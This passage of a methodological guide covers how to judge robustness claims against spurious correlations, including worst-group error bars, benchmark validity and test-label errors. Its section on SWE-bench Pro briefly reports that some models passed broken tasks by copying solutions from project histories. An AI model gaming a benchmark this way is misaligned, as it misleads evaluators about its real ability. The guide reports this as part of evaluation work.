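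The validation set has to be large enough for step 3. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes experiments with only two examples in each minority group. Validation accuracy always overstated test accuracy, and was sometimes highest for the wrong settings. A model that is right on half of a group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both examples correctly, so among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly do so.

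Information about the test set can also leak into training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) identifies pretrained weights and the choice of settings as two possible routes. It suggests using weights pretrained without labels and evaluating on several test domains instead of one.

### The share of the gap recovered

A gain of 5 points means more when 6 were possible than when 30 were. The share of the gap recovered takes this into account:

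$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{remedy}-\text{ERM}}{\text{reference}-\text{ERM}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on the same test set, and the reference is a model that does not have the problem, or suffers less from it. The choice of reference depends on the question:

- A method that uses group labels shows how much a remedy loses by doing without them.
- ERM trained on repaired data shows how much of the damage the remedy undoes. On the CIFAR-10N "Worst" labels, ERM scored 76.9%, generalised cross-entropy 81.7% and ERM with clean labels 92.2%, so the robust loss recovered 31% of the gap.
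- A model trained on plenty of deployment data shows what the same architecture could achieve after a shift.
- On artificial data, the best possible accuracy may be known, such as 75% on Coloured MNIST.

An accuracy of 100% is usually a poor reference, because few tasks allow it.

JTT scored 83.1% on the worst Waterbirds group in SpuCo. The table shows the share JTT recovered, measured against two ERM baselines and two references. Dispel retrains the last layer using a small group-balanced data set.

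| ERM baseline | Reference: group balancing, 88.1% | Reference: Dispel, 92.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 65.7% | 78% | 64% |
| 80.1% | 38% | 24% |

With the better baseline, and with group balancing as the reference, the calculation is $(83.1-80.1)/(88.1-80.1)=3.0/8.0=38\%$. JTT also lowered average accuracy from 97.8% to 90.6%, whereas group balancing lowered it only to 95.5%. JTT would have been a poor trade-off for a user who expects the same mix of groups in deployment as in training.

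The share of the gap that a remedy recovers is unstable when the gap is small, so it should always appear next to the accuracies. JTT's accuracy had a spread of 3.5 points over three runs. An accuracy 3.5 points below JTT's mean would be slightly worse than ERM's, while one 3.5 points above it would recover 81% of the gap.

### Error bars for the smallest group

Worst-group accuracy often depends on a small fraction of the test set. If a group's true accuracy is 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples in the group.

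| Test examples in the group | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 |

For very small groups, this formula is only a rough guide. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin, 6.1 points for 500 examples.

Running more seeds does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same test examples. Results also vary between seeds, and three seeds are too few to estimate that variation well. If the 3.5 points for JTT are a standard deviation across three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for JTT's mean extends about 8.7 points either way.

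Taking the minimum over groups biases measured accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and the test set has 100 examples of each. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 76% on average. A remedy tested on many small groups therefore looks worse than the same remedy tested on a few large ones.

When two models are tested on the same examples, comparing their predictions example by example is more informative than calculating a separate margin of error for each model. Suppose ERM is right on 80 of 100 examples in a group and the remedy is right on 85. If only the remedy is right on ten examples and only ERM is right on five, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.30, which is no real evidence of an improvement. With ten times as many examples and the same proportions, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

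### Gains by type of shift

SubpopBench compares 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. It separates four types of shift, where an attribute is a property such as background or sex:

| Type of shift | What is wrong with the training data | Gain from balancing while learning features | Gain from balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the class | −0.3 | +8.1 |
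| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare in every class | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | A class is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute is missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains over ERM are in average worst-group accuracy. In the main results, no method receives group labels, so methods that would otherwise balance groups balance classes instead. Balancing the last layer helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance. Neither kind of balancing helped with missing attributes, as we would expect from the argument about empty groups.

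An average over data sets can hide this pattern. Last-layer retraining averaged 66.2% over the 12 data sets, while ERM averaged 59.9%. The whole gain came from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays. On the other eight, last-layer retraining was on average 0.6 points worse than ERM.

Yang and colleagues also found a better way to decide when to stop training if group labels are unavailable. On six data sets, stopping at the highest worst-class validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, so it can be used when nobody can label groups. This method should work less well if the model's failures are spread evenly over the classes.

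Worst-group accuracy can also rise while precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, falls. In a hypothetical clinic with 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, ERM detects 60 of the sick and raises 20 false alarms. After a remedy, the model detects 85 and raises 135. Accuracy in the worse class rises from 60% to 85%, but precision falls from 75% to 39%. In SubpopBench, higher worst-group accuracy accompanied lower worst-case precision on several data sets, so a clinic should ask for both figures.

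### Harder tests in SpuCo

Joshi and colleagues argue that Waterbirds and CelebA are too simple because each has only two classes and one easily learned spurious feature. They built SpuCoAnimals from ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In the training set, each kind of animal appears in its usual setting 20 times as often as in an unusual one. They trained networks from random weights and tested them on 500 images per group.

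| Method | Group labels used for training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 9.5% | 84.6% |
| JTT | None | 11.8% | 60.6% |
| Spare (balances inferred groups) | None | 31.2% | 46.8% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 36.7% | 50.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 42.6% | 69.0% |
| Group balancing with augmentation | Training set | 49.1% | 59.9% |

JTT seemed to recover much of the gap on Waterbirds, but here its worst-group accuracy was hardly better than ERM's and its average accuracy was much worse. Even the best method misclassified half of the examples in its worst group.

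A second data set, SpuCoMNIST, lets researchers add label noise to coloured digits. In experiments where 99.5% of each class had its usual colour, changing 0.1% of the labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for Group DRO and from 76.8% to 64.2% for group balancing. Most mislabelled digits come from the common groups, and the wrong label puts them in a rare group of another class. Since rare groups make up 0.5% of each class, about one in six of their examples would then be mislabelled. A remedy that works on a clean benchmark may therefore fail on data with very few wrong labels.

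### When benchmarks disagree

A method that does well on Waterbirds can do badly on NICO++. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that last-layer retraining had the best published SubpopBench score on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlation. ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they compare an ERM model with one trained on reweighted groups, using the true labels of the worst test group:

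$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs, ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in NICO++. If $K$ is an average per example, as its size suggests, then on Waterbirds the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that ERM does.

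ImageNetBG, a test with changed backgrounds, met none of the requirements. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across the dataset's groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI failed the third requirement, which fits the earlier finding that most of its sentence pairs contain no negation word. This failure makes MultiNLI weaker evidence about spurious features.

Bell and colleagues advise users to calculate $K$ for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. This requires group labels. When they tested the advice by treating each of eight data sets in turn as new, it gave the best result, or tied for it, on five. On average, it scored only 0.3 points higher than always using Group DRO, the best method when all benchmarks count. Always using resampling, the best method when only valid benchmarks count, scored 0.8 points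 higher than Group DRO on the same eight data sets. Most of the difference between resampling and the advice comes from MetaShift, where the advice led to LISA, which scored 72.3%, while resampling scored 80.0%. The closest benchmark is a reasonable source of candidate methods, but users should choose between them by testing them on their own validation data.

### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate in training conditions are often more accurate under shift too, and when the two accuracies are plotted against each other for many models, the points lie close to a rising line. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". It suggests that the best way to prepare for a shift is to improve accuracy in training conditions, which agrees with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that carefully tuned ERM matched specialised methods.

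*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) objects that such benchmarks may contain no shift that makes a spurious feature harmful. For example, suppose a model classifies a random share of Coloured MNIST images by colour and the rest by shape. Shape is right 75% of the time in both training and testing, and colour is right 85% of the time in training.

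| Images on which the model follows colour | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy if colour is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the third column, colour has become less reliable but is still more reliable than shape, so the models that rely most on this shortcut score highest. Out-of-distribution accuracy therefore still rises with in-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The ranking reverses only when colour becomes less reliable than shape, as in the last column.

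*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets in its audit still showed accuracy on the line. The audit covered data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The same article gives a medical example of a dangerous shortcut. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube can miss the condition in untreated patients.

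A test with a reversed shortcut provides little evidence of robustness to that shortcut if the training data already contain the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that adding a training domain with a reversed link between colour and label brought accuracy in the worst Coloured MNIST domain much closer to typical accuracy.

Averages over a test set can also hide harmful shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which models that were more accurate in training conditions were *less* accurate under shift. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. In one example from MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better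 overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. Such a search can also find chance patterns, so researchers should confirm any subset it finds with examples or models not used in the search.

These results show that a benchmark with accuracy on the line is weak evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in deployment, but they do not show that these shortcuts are common. If the user expects deployment to resemble such a benchmark, a better ERM model is still a sensible choice.

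### Wrong answers in the test set

Every comparison so far assumes that the test labels are right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets of images, text and audio, then had people check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

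Newer benchmarks for language models can be much worse. SWE-bench Pro asks a model to change a real software project so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and withdrew the recommendation that July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of these, a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all tasks are broken, not counting any flawed tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

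Some hidden tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

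As with noisy validation labels, evenly spread errors tend to preserve the order of models, while errors that one model has learned to repeat can reverse it. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 photographs, 60 of them with wrong labels:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 correctly labelled photographs | 870 | 860 |
| Predicts the true class on the 60 others | 50 | 15 |
| Predicts the wrong recorded label on the 60 others | 5 | 40 |
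| Measured accuracy | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| True accuracy | 92.0% | 87.5% |

Model B scores 2.5 points higher on the recorded labels but 4.5 points lower on the true ones. If the training and test labels share mistakes, a remedy for label noise can therefore look harmful because it stops the model from learning those mistakes.

To rank two models, reviewers need to check the test labels only for examples on which the models disagree, because correcting any other label changes both scores equally. They do this without seeing which model made which prediction.

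### Checklist for a robustness claim

- **Target:** Which change does the claim cover, and does the user expect that change in deployment?
- **Baseline:** Did ERM have the same pretraining, augmentation, early stopping and number of trials?
- **Labels:** Did the remedy use group labels or clean labels, for training or for choosing settings, that the user will not have?
- **Test set:** Did anyone use it to choose settings, or could the pretraining data contain it?
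- **Both accuracies:** How much average accuracy or precision did the worst group's gain cost?
- **Size of the gain:** What share of the gap did the remedy recover, and from which reference?
- **Uncertainty:** How many test examples does the smallest group have, how many seeds did the researchers run, and is the gain larger than the margin of error?
- **Harmful shortcut:** Does ERM fail on some groups of this benchmark, or does higher accuracy in training conditions simply bring higher accuracy under shift?
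- **Other data:** Does the gain appear on several data sets, or does one of them supply most of the average?
- **Test labels:** Has anyone checked the answers on which the remedy and ERM disagree?
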